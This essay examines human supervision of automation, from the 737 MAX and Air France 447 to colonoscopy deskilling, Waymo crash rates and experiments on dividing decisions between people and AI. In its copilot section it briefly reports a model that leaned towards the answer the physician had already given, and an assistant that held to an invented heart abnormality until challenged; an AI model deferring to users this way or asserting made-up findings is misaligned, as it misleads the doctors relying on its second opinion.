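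During design and certification, Boeing had also relied on assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions. The Indonesian report, as summarised in GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*, found that these assumptions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong, and that they helped make relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. Boeing had also rejected a light to indicate MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

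Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The NTSB notes that Boeing had by then given information about MCAS to every airline that flew the MAX, which makes it harder to blame this second crash on secrecy alone. But Bainbridge had warned that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom if they never practise it, and a written notice is even less effective than classroom teaching.

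Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that Ethiopia's investigators blamed only Boeing and called the dive unrecoverable. Their American and French counterparts accepted Boeing's role but also identified pilot error as a critical factor. Both views are compatible with the conclusion that the design should never have let one faulty sensor put a crew in that position.

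Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column.

Suppose each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000 (an invented figure). Software that relies on one sensor will receive bad data that often. If the two sensors fail independently, both will be wrong on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. This calculation does not hold if a single cause can affect both. Air France 447 lost three sources of airspeed data at once, probably because of the same ice. A second sensor therefore protects poorly against bad weather, but it protects very well against a broken part, and better than training pilots to counteract the software.

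### Do people lose skills that they stop using?

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task. Accident reports can't measure it, because nobody tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots on routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747 simulator, with varying amounts of automation.

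The pilots' skill in scanning the instruments and handling the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

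This supports half of Bainbridge's argument. She expected both kinds of skill to deteriorate, but handling the aircraft seems to last better than she feared. But the study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so some of the pilots tested may never have been good at the thinking tasks. Most had presumably learned to fly by hand before they flew automated airliners, and the result may not hold for pilots who didn't.

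The best-known medical evidence concerns software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

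Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without the software, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Whether doctors used the software depended on the date of the examination, so they couldn't reserve it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to get used to AI or not, and other things may have changed between the two periods. For example, the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may search less carefully whether or not they are used to AI.

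Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Someone who is used to a machine pointing things out may look less carefully on days without it. Researchers could test this by taking the software away for several weeks and measuring how quickly detection recovers. The faster it recovers, the more likely it is that the cause was habit rather than lost skill.

Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and bases his account of lost skill on this one study. He concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. He chose his sources selectively, so he may have missed or left out a replication or a contrary result.

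A loss of this size wouldn't by itself be a reason to give up the software. Let *g* be the gain in detection when doctors have it, *l* the loss when experienced users work without it, and *f* the share of examinations in which it is available. Doctors will detect more adenomas overall if *f* × *g* is greater than (1 − *f*) × *l*, which means that

*f* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

In the colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, the gain in detection was 14.4 points. With a loss of 6 points, the software would have to be available in at least 29% of examinations to do more good than harm. In a trial with 1,058 patients that Sánchez also describes, detection rose less, from 20.3% to 29.1%, which raises the threshold to 41%. The calculation combines results from different places and counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one. A hospital that uses the software every day would be well above both thresholds.

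The same reasoning is less comforting for airlines. Automation is available on nearly every flight, so its average effect can be very good. But when it is unavailable, pilots are often facing an emergency, where lost skill does the most damage.

### What aviation did

Airlines have long used simulators to rehearse failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise in the air. After the crash of Air France 447, the BEA recommended regular exercises in approaching and recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. Since March 2019, a US rule has required airlines to give pilots simulator practice in full stalls, hand-flying without reliable airspeed and recovery from extreme positions.

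Pilots usually know what is coming when they practise emergencies. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that they had to practise regularly. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies arose in the familiar way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A good score in a scheduled exercise is therefore weak evidence of how a pilot will cope with a surprise.

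The BEA had reached a similar view from one accident, and it recommended building surprise into training. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), a small simulator study, provides some experimental support for this. Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had trained with varied, unpredictable scenarios coped better with an unexpected problem than those who had trained with predictable ones. The study can't show whether the benefit lasts for years or prevents accidents.

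No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

A second remedy is to fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Asiana had a policy of using all the automation and did not encourage manual flying. The NTSB thought that with more manual practice in the 777, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. This is an expert judgement about one pilot, and no trial has tested it.

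Casner and colleagues' findings suggest that the kind of practice matters. Pilots who steer by hand while the computer works out the route and displays where to point the nose are practising the skill that lasts best. They would probably benefit more if they also had to track their position and plan the next step themselves.

Airlines also give the second pilot explicit monitoring duties, such as checking the speed and confirming each mode change that the other pilot announces. These duties help little if pilots don't carry them out. Asiana required such announcements, but the pilot flying apparently didn't announce "flight level change", and his colleague was probably busy with the flaps. Monitoring can also detect a problem without saving the aircraft. On Air France 447, the second copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The BEA judged that his instructions, though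 imprecise, would have been enough in the short term, but the pilot flying did not correct the climb sufficiently.

When pilots don't understand what the system is doing, they can step down to a simpler level of automation. They might select a heading and height themselves instead of following the programmed route, or disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. The Lion Air captain who switched off the automatic trim did something similar, and it worked. The Asiana pilot also disconnected his autopilot, but the autothrottle stayed on in a mode he didn't understand. Stepping down helps only if the pilot knows which systems are still working and which tasks are now theirs.

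In October 2026, the pilot Alex Fiorini told a business-aviation safety meeting that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*.

It is hard to say how many accidents all this has prevented. Fourth-generation jets have had no fatal loss-of-control accidents recently, as one would expect if the training worked, but equipment also improved. Air France, for example, had begun replacing the type of speed probe that failed, and had modified its first aircraft two days before the accident. Fatal accidents are now so rare that comparing airlines with different training could take decades. Testing crews with unannounced failures in a simulator would give an answer much sooner, if airlines were willing to do it and publish the results.

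## How far does the comparison with pilots and autopilots carry over to AI?

Aviation shows how people fail when they supervise machines, but it is a poor guide to how much AI will improve decisions in hospitals and courts. Cockpit automation works within tested limits, and airlines train crews to use it. Chatbots have no such limits, and a doctor can consult one without being trained to use it. Driving is a closer test, because some automated cars need a driver to watch them and others have no driver. Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often than human drivers, so at least one dangerous job can be done well without a person ready to take over at every moment.

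### From autopilot to copilot

In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) want medicine to learn from aviation's early mistakes with automation. They argue that the aviation industry took decades to deal with pilots' loss of manual skill and awareness. Medicine has borrowed practices from flight safety before, such as surgical checklists and simulation training. Three of the ten authors work in Lufthansa's flight safety department, and most of the others work in eye medicine.

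They would have doctors treat AI as a "digital copilot" instead of an autopilot. The doctor remains the pilot in command and answers for the overall judgement, while the software adds consistency and precision. In their scheme, automation and the doctor's control can vary separately. A clinic can automate a lot and still leave the doctor in real control, which they consider the best combination. It can also automate a lot and leave the doctor to click through the results. Rigid protocols can take control away from doctors even without automation.

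They make five proposals:

- Doctors regularly handle some cases without AI, and hospitals measure how well they do. Britain's diabetic eye-screening programme already tests its human graders regularly.
- Trainees learn to examine patients and reason about a diagnosis before they get AI tools.
- The profession agrees on what every doctor who uses AI should know about it, including how it fails.
- Teams rehearse cases in which the AI is wrong, and hospitals sometimes switch it off without notice.
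- Doctors understand a system well enough to notice when they have lost track of what it is doing. They then rely on it less or turn it off, as pilots should.

Ong and colleagues didn't test any of these measures. Unaided cases and unannounced breaks look the most useful because they would show whether doctors can still work without the software. The simulator studies of pilots also support practising with surprises. Ong and colleagues' claim that lost skill is reversible needs more evidence in medicine. The Polish colonoscopy study they cite didn't test whether the doctors' detection rates recovered.

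*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, draws four familiar lessons from aviation, about vigilance, sudden takeovers, lost skills and excessive trust. It also suggests that the machine should sometimes monitor the person, as a spelling checker does. Some specialists proposed this for cockpits when autopilots were new, and it has worked well there in ground-proximity warnings and envelope protection. The Kenyan clinics' tool worked similarly, commenting on the clinician's notes.

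The article argues that the human should stay in charge, partly because everyone then knows who is accountable. It accepts that human oversight doesn't always produce better results. Calling the AI a "copilot" is therefore partly a claim about who should have authority, and evidence about accuracy can't establish that claim.

The copilot comparison also overstates what most AI systems can do. An airline's copilot is a qualified pilot who can land the aircraft if the captain collapses. A good copilot also objects when the captain is wrong. Communications of the ACM cites the Tenerife disaster of 1977, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their captain played a part. The analysis from the model that gave American physicians a second opinion similarly tended to lean towards the answer the physician had already given.

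A pilot writing in Air Facts Journal (2023) offers a better argument for the comparison. Cirrus, a maker of small aircraft, fitted its planes with whole-aircraft parachutes, but at first pilots' standard training didn't cover them. Once it did, fatal accidents fell sharply. The article gives no figures, and other things may have changed too, but a safety device plausibly does little for people who haven't practised using it. The writer is less convincing in blaming both 737 MAX crashes on pilots who gave the automation too much authority. Nobody had told Lion Air's pilots about the software involved, and they wouldn't have learned about it by being more assertive.

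### A physician's objection

In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026) responds to a doctor who wondered, after their flight landed automatically in thick fog, how soon medicine would hand over its trickiest diagnoses to machines. Lazarus, also a physician, considers this the wrong lesson. An automatic landing system does one narrow job, on a fixed runway, under explicit rules. Medicine's hardest problems are ambiguous and keep changing, and people may disagree about what the treatment should achieve. He concludes that medicine has no moment at which the human should step aside entirely because the machine sees better.

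Eye screening is a counterexample. In a clinic with no eye specialist, the referral software detects eye disease better than anyone in the room. It matters less whether the software is also better than a specialist if the specialist's reading would come much later. This task even resembles the landing in fog, because the software checks one kind of picture for one disease.

But the counterexample is narrow, and Lazarus is right about much of what happens after the referral. Kundu (2021), in *How will artificial intelligence change medical training?*, gives the example of a treatment that would lengthen a patient's life but make it worse. Kundu leaves such decisions to the people concerned, because better predictions of how much longer and how much worse that life would be can't determine whether to prefer it.

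Lazarus's ideal is the pilot who knows when to trust the instruments and when to question them. However, most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did so in the wrong cases, and people who consulted a faulty chatbot usually followed its wrong answers. Lazarus also calls autopilot "abdication", which contradicts his own explanation that pilots oversee an automatic landing from start to finish.

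### What pilots have that other users of AI often lack

An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and Ong and colleagues note that pilots may not use it beyond them. A doctor, however, can ask a general chatbot about a rash, a drug dose and a rare cancer without knowing whether anyone has tested it on all three. The eye-screening software is closer to the landing system in this respect, so the important difference is between narrow and open-ended systems, not between aviation and medicine.

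Aviation engineers also design warnings for when a system reaches its limits. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected when the speed readings disagreed, and the crew at least knew they had to fly. A language model, by contrast, may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. AMIE, the cardiologists' assistant, withdrew an invented heart abnormality only when a cardiologist questioned it. Ong and colleagues leave open whether developers can build comparable limits and warnings into generative AI. Cockpits aren't perfect either, since Asiana's pilots didn't notice that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed.

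The autopilot also has an easier kind of task, because it controls a physical process that engineers understand well and everybody on board wants to land safely. People disagree about how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a new crime, and in Dane County, whether the judge clearly did better than the algorithm depended on that comparison.

A pilot who raises the nose sees the effect within seconds, but a radiologist may learn about a missed cancer a year later or never. Bail judges also get little feedback. Both the person and the software can therefore keep making mistakes for a long time before anyone notices.

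Pilots also share their passengers' danger, whereas judges don't share the harm to a defendant they jail when they should have released them. The personal risks judges face may even encourage harshness, as they seemed to before elections.

When an airliner crashes, investigators publish what they find, and the lesson can reach every airline. ICAO changed its rules on collision warnings the year after Überlingen. Ong and colleagues describe safety governance in healthcare as more fragmented and less well funded than in aviation. Some AI errors would go unreported even with a good reporting system, because a doctor who believes a chatbot's wrong answer doesn't know there is anything to report.

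Training differs just as much between pilots and eye surgeons. Ong and colleagues report that European rules require airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Some eye surgeons practise handling a dangerous complication of cataract surgery in which the gel inside the eye escapes, but hospitals hold these drills irregularly.

These differences weaken the argument that doctors will be safer with AI because pilots are safer with autopilots. Aviation's low accident rate comes from the automation together with its limits, alarms, investigations and training, so a hospital that buys only the software can't expect the same result.

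Several differences between flying and AI-supported decision-making strengthen the warning from aviation. Pilots have quick feedback, regular practice and their own lives at stake, yet some still lose track of what the automation is doing. People who use AI without those advantages will probably do worse.

The warning from aviation is weaker for clinics and courts, because few decisions there require someone to take over within seconds. A radiologist can look at a scan again or ask a colleague, while a flight crew must work out what has gone wrong as the aircraft keeps moving. Automated anaesthesia is an exception, because the doctor must know when to switch to manual control. The danger for most doctors and judges is that they accept a wrong answer they had time to check.

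### Cars that need a watcher

Driving does require fast reactions. With partial automation (Level 2), such as Ford's BlueCruise, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. A Level 4 car can drive without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as on mapped streets in a particular city.

A Level 2 driver shares the passengers' danger, as a pilot does, but this doesn't ensure that the driver pays attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising the automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Communications of the ACM cites studies in which drivers reacted more slowly to hazards when adaptive cruise control controlled their speed.

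Paid supervisors can fail too. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been distracted by a phone.

Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate for Level 2 cars from the American reports, because companies have to report crashes that involve automation but not how far the cars drove. Most of the Level 2 reports concern Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. There is therefore stronger evidence that people supervise these cars badly than there is on whether the cars are safer overall than ordinary ones.

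### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal. The main difficulty was that Waymo had to report even trivial contacts, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024, including doubtful ones, and compared them with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

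| Area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human one. The Austin figure comes from only two crashes.

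At each area's human crash rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes, three times as many as Waymo. This comparison accounts for the differences in human crash rates between the four areas, and for Waymo doing more than half of its driving in Phoenix. The researchers excluded 308 incidents as too minor, but they would have to have been wrong about 128 of those for the difference to disappear, so the exclusions can't easily explain it.

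Waymo's cars had injury-causing crashes 81% less often than human drivers, but this figure exaggerates how well the cars drive. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so nobody inside could be hurt. The human crash data also covers larger areas than Waymo's. The San Francisco data, for example, includes Oakland, where Waymo wasn't operating.

The peer-reviewed comparisons come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and did not do significantly worse in any of eleven crash types.

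CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (July 2026) reported that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted two more Waymo studies, on the time and location of driving. Time matters because human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. Waymo's *do time of day and day of week matter*, which covers 127 million miles, found fewer injury crashes and airbag deployments than the human benchmark at every time it examined.

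CleanTechnica argues that Waymo's fairly new cars should be compared with other new cars, which have better safety equipment than older ones. An earlier insurance study made that comparison over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with driver assistance. Waymo published that study too, but insurance claims don't depend on anyone's reading of crash reports. The IIHS study is more independent, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

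Fatal crashes are too rare for a firm comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the human rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over the same distance, and chance alone could easily move such a small number up or down.

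The results also apply only where Waymo chooses to drive. In May 2026 it suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones, Tucson.com reported in *Data*. This is how an operating limit should work, because the company stopped using the cars in conditions where it doubted their performance instead of counting on a passenger to take over.

### What does the watcher add?

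Waymo's record compares software driving alone with people driving alone. To measure what a safety driver adds, researchers would have to run the same software on the same streets with and without one.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates per mile in San Francisco for driverless cars, automated cars with a safety driver, and Uber's human drivers. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as Uber's drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often, and Cruise's more often. The samples were too small for firm conclusions, and most of the supervised driving took place earlier, when the software was presumably worse. Companies also tend to remove safety drivers once they trust the software, so driverless cars should crash less often even if safety drivers prevent crashes.

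The IIHS data provide some weak evidence that safety drivers prevent some of the crashes their cars would otherwise cause. Among the automated cars' crashes that were serious enough to count, across all companies, the researchers thought the automated car was or might have been mainly responsible in 4 of the 53 with a safety driver aboard (8%) and 19 of the 105 without one (18%). But the numbers are small, and the companies used safety drivers in different places and with different software.

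Having someone monitor an immature system may therefore be worthwhile, even if that person misses a lot. Waymo's later record shows that a mature system with no safety driver can be much safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show that other companies can remove theirs. Cruise also removed its safety drivers, and stopped its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

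Waymo's staff can assist its driverless cars remotely, and a car in difficulty can usually stop, which an aircraft in flight can't. So Waymo has removed the person who must react within a second but kept people who can help when there is more time. Eye screening also allows time for human help, because a patient whose photograph the software can't read can see a specialist the following week.

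## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should go to a person?

Eye-screening software passes the photographs it can't read to a person, and an institution can do the same with cases the software answers with low confidence. Under this approach, called selective automation, the system decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest. The Swedish mammography trial used a milder kind of sorting, in which a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

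In a large fact-checking experiment, selective automation was slightly more accurate than either the AI alone or people advised by the AI. Its advantage over the AI alone may almost disappear with a stronger model.

### A rule for dividing the cases

The working paper *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is true. The system reports a probability *x* that the statement is true. The rule requires this probability to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements given 0.8 are true. A system's raw scores may not be calibrated, but anyone with enough past cases can correct them. If only 75% of the statements scored 0.9 are true, the corrected score is 0.75.

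A system that decides alone answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x* decides correctly. The system should decide a case when max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide it otherwise. Here are two invented cases:

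| | Confident case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the statement is true, *x* | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Machine alone is right, max(*x*, 1 − *x*) | 95% | 55% |
| Person who sees *x* is right, *V*(*x*) | 88% | 65% |
| Who should decide | Machine | Person |

When the machine is confident, people could be right 95% of the time by always agreeing with it, but they score 88% because they sometimes reject its answer, usually wrongly. When the machine is uncertain, it is hardly better than chance, and a person who looks the matter up does better. Someone who made perfect use of *x* would never do worse than the machine, so the rule gives cases to the machine only because people make poor use of good advice.

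Researchers can measure *V*(*x*) by showing people the probabilities and counting how often people are right at each probability. If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, the curve also predicts the results of designs that nobody has tried. Agarwal and colleagues tested such predictions.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia text and tables. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. The model had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate judgements also improved their chances of winning $20.

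People were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but the gap was much larger in some cases. When *x* was 0.5, people were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI would have done alone.

The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of five designs. In September 2024 they tested the designs on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every design.

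| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's view | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see *x* | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its view | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see *x* | 75.1% | 74.9% |

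(In the last two designs, participants judged only the uncertain statements, and the researchers added the AI's expected accuracy on the others.)

The best design was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw *x* and decided every case, which is a small synergy. The pooled experiments gave some support to dividing the work within a case. Here, dividing the cases between people and the AI produced synergy, which advice alone did not.

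When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, showing them *x*, the AI's probability that a statement is true, raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. That makes sense, because a probability of 0.45 or 0.6 gives little indication of whether a statement is true. When people decided every case, seeing *x* raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Showing them one of only three values, 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81, worked about as well as showing the exact number.

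Selective automation also saved people a lot of time. They spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement and could see *x*. When they decided only the uncertain statements, without seeing the AI's assessment, the average across all statements fell to 16 seconds.

All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured results, but two of the errors were larger than chance would easily explain. People without the AI's view did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. People who saw *x* did worse than the first group had done under the same design. Neither error changes which design performed best.

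### Why people rejected good advice

The participants mainly overrated what they knew or had found out for themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if participants had given their own information its proper weight, but by only 0.1 points if their distrust of the AI had been corrected.

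Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when *x* was 1 than when it was 0.5. This did little to reduce the quality of their own information, so reduced effort explains less of the problem than overconfidence does.

Professionals may make different mistakes. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Moehring, describes another of his experiments, in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, yet giving them its assessment didn't improve their accuracy on average. They became more accurate when its prediction was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight.

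In both experiments, people would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident. When it was uncertain, showing its view to fact-checkers made almost no difference, but showing it to radiologists made their judgements worse. A hospital that adopts selective automation may therefore do better to hide the AI's probability from radiologists who read the uncertain scans.

### What changes when the model improves

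GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. They gave Sol web access and asked it for probabilities on 5,000 of the statements, then calibrated these and combined them with the *V*(*x*) curve from the first stage.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
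| People decide everything and see *x* | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mixed design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in the best design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People still decide about one statement in seven, but this raises accuracy by only an estimated 0.4 percentage points over full automation. Most of those statements are near the edge of the range in which people do better, so a person's advantage on them is small. Out of 10,000 statements, people would decide 1,390 to get about 40 more right. This is about 35 human decisions for each extra correct answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o.

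If an institution insists on human approval, the figures for people deciding every case matter more. With GPT-4o, this arrangement was slightly better than leaving everything to the AI, but with Sol it would lower accuracy by more than three points, because people who rejected advice in the same way would overturn more correct answers.

These are calculations, not results from a new experiment with people. They assume that a person who sees 0.6 from Sol would be right as often as a person who saw 0.6 from GPT-4o. That could easily be wrong. GPT-4o had no web access, so participants could find information it lacked by searching. Sol could search too, so if it is still uncertain about a statement, a web search may not help a person either. In that case the table overstates what people would add.

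Sol often gave rounded probabilities, which makes it harder to tell uncertain statements apart. The researchers also examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than its score of 86.4% suggests, but it may have found some of the official answers online.

### Counting the same evidence twice

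Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, then sees a shadow on an X-ray that makes pneumonia four times as likely as the alternative, or 80%. An AI examines the same shadow and also reports 80%. The probability should stay at 80%, because the AI has added no new evidence. If the doctor counted its report as separate evidence, the odds would wrongly rise to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. That figure would be correct if the AI had instead used an equally informative blood test that the doctor hadn't seen.

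This mistake is called *correlation neglect*, and Krass reports that the radiologists made it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models its effects mathematically and shows how valuable separate evidence can be. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, it is 83%.

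In their model, somebody estimates an unknown quantity, and the measure of error is the average squared difference from the truth. The model describes each source of information by its precision, which is higher when the source is less noisy. Let *b* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* that of the person's own evidence and *m* that of the machine's. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. The expected errors are

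- person alone: 1/(*b* + *h*)
- machine alone: 1/(*b* + *m*)
- person who sees the machine's answer and neglects the overlap: 1/*t* + 2λ*m*/*t*², where *t* = *b* + *h* + *m*.

In the last formula, 1/*t* is the error if all the evidence were separate, and the rest is the penalty for overlap. With *b* and *h* both equal to 1 and an overlap of 60%, the best arrangement changes as the machine improves:

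| Machine's precision, *m* | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine | Smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.504 | Person alone |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | Person with machine |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | Machine alone |

A weak machine makes the person's decisions slightly worse here, because it adds little new evidence and the person double-counts evidence they already had. A machine about as good as the person improves their decisions. A still better machine should decide alone, because the person's double counting reduces accuracy more than their extra knowledge improves it.

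If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak machine improves the person's decisions. If it is very high (above 75% when *b* equals *h*), the combination is never best, so the person should decide alone until the machine becomes more accurate, and the machine alone after that. In every case, the machine alone eventually becomes the best option if it keeps improving and people keep neglecting the overlap. People who allowed for the overlap correctly would do at least as well with the machine's answer as either they or the machine would alone.

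Amin and colleagues present no data and assume that people know exactly how accurate both they and the machine are. The fact-checkers clearly didn't know their own accuracy. But the model is one way to explain why the same software might help a nurse who has only talked to the patient and hinder a specialist who has already studied the scan.

It also suggests building software to predict what people miss, even if this makes the software less impressive on its own. For example, a hospital could have the AI read the patient's old records while the radiologist reads the scan. In the fact-checking experiment, people and GPT-4o seem to have shared little evidence, since their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated after controlling for whether the statement was true. The *V*(*x*) method is less reliable when the person and the AI share a lot of evidence, because people's accuracy may then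 depend on more than the number they see.

### Teaching a machine when to hand over

Computer scientists call a related approach *learning to defer*. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how to train a system both to classify cases and to choose which ones to hand over to an expert. Ideally, the system hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. The designer can add a penalty for using the expert's time, so that the system hands over a case only if the expert is sufficiently more likely to be right.

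The system learns from past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer. It treats "ask the expert" as one more label, so for a photograph that might show a cat, a dog or a horse, it has four choices. Training rewards choosing "ask the expert" when the expert got that photograph right.

A simpler method trains the classifier separately, then compares its confidence with an estimate of the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag object that this may waste training on cases the expert already handles well. If the classifier is too simple to learn two groups of patients at once, it may fit neither well. It would do better to learn the group the expert finds hard and leave the other patients to the expert.

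They tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated person who made mistakes as often as real people had on each picture. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time. Their system decided about half of the pictures itself, with 99.2% accuracy, and the system and person together were right 96.3% of the time. The simpler method decided 79% of the pictures and was right 95.1% of the time overall, no better than the person alone.

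Their experiments mostly used simulated experts, who don't get tired, change their habits or react to the cases they receive. *V*(*x*) differs mainly in that it measures how real people respond to what the system shows them.

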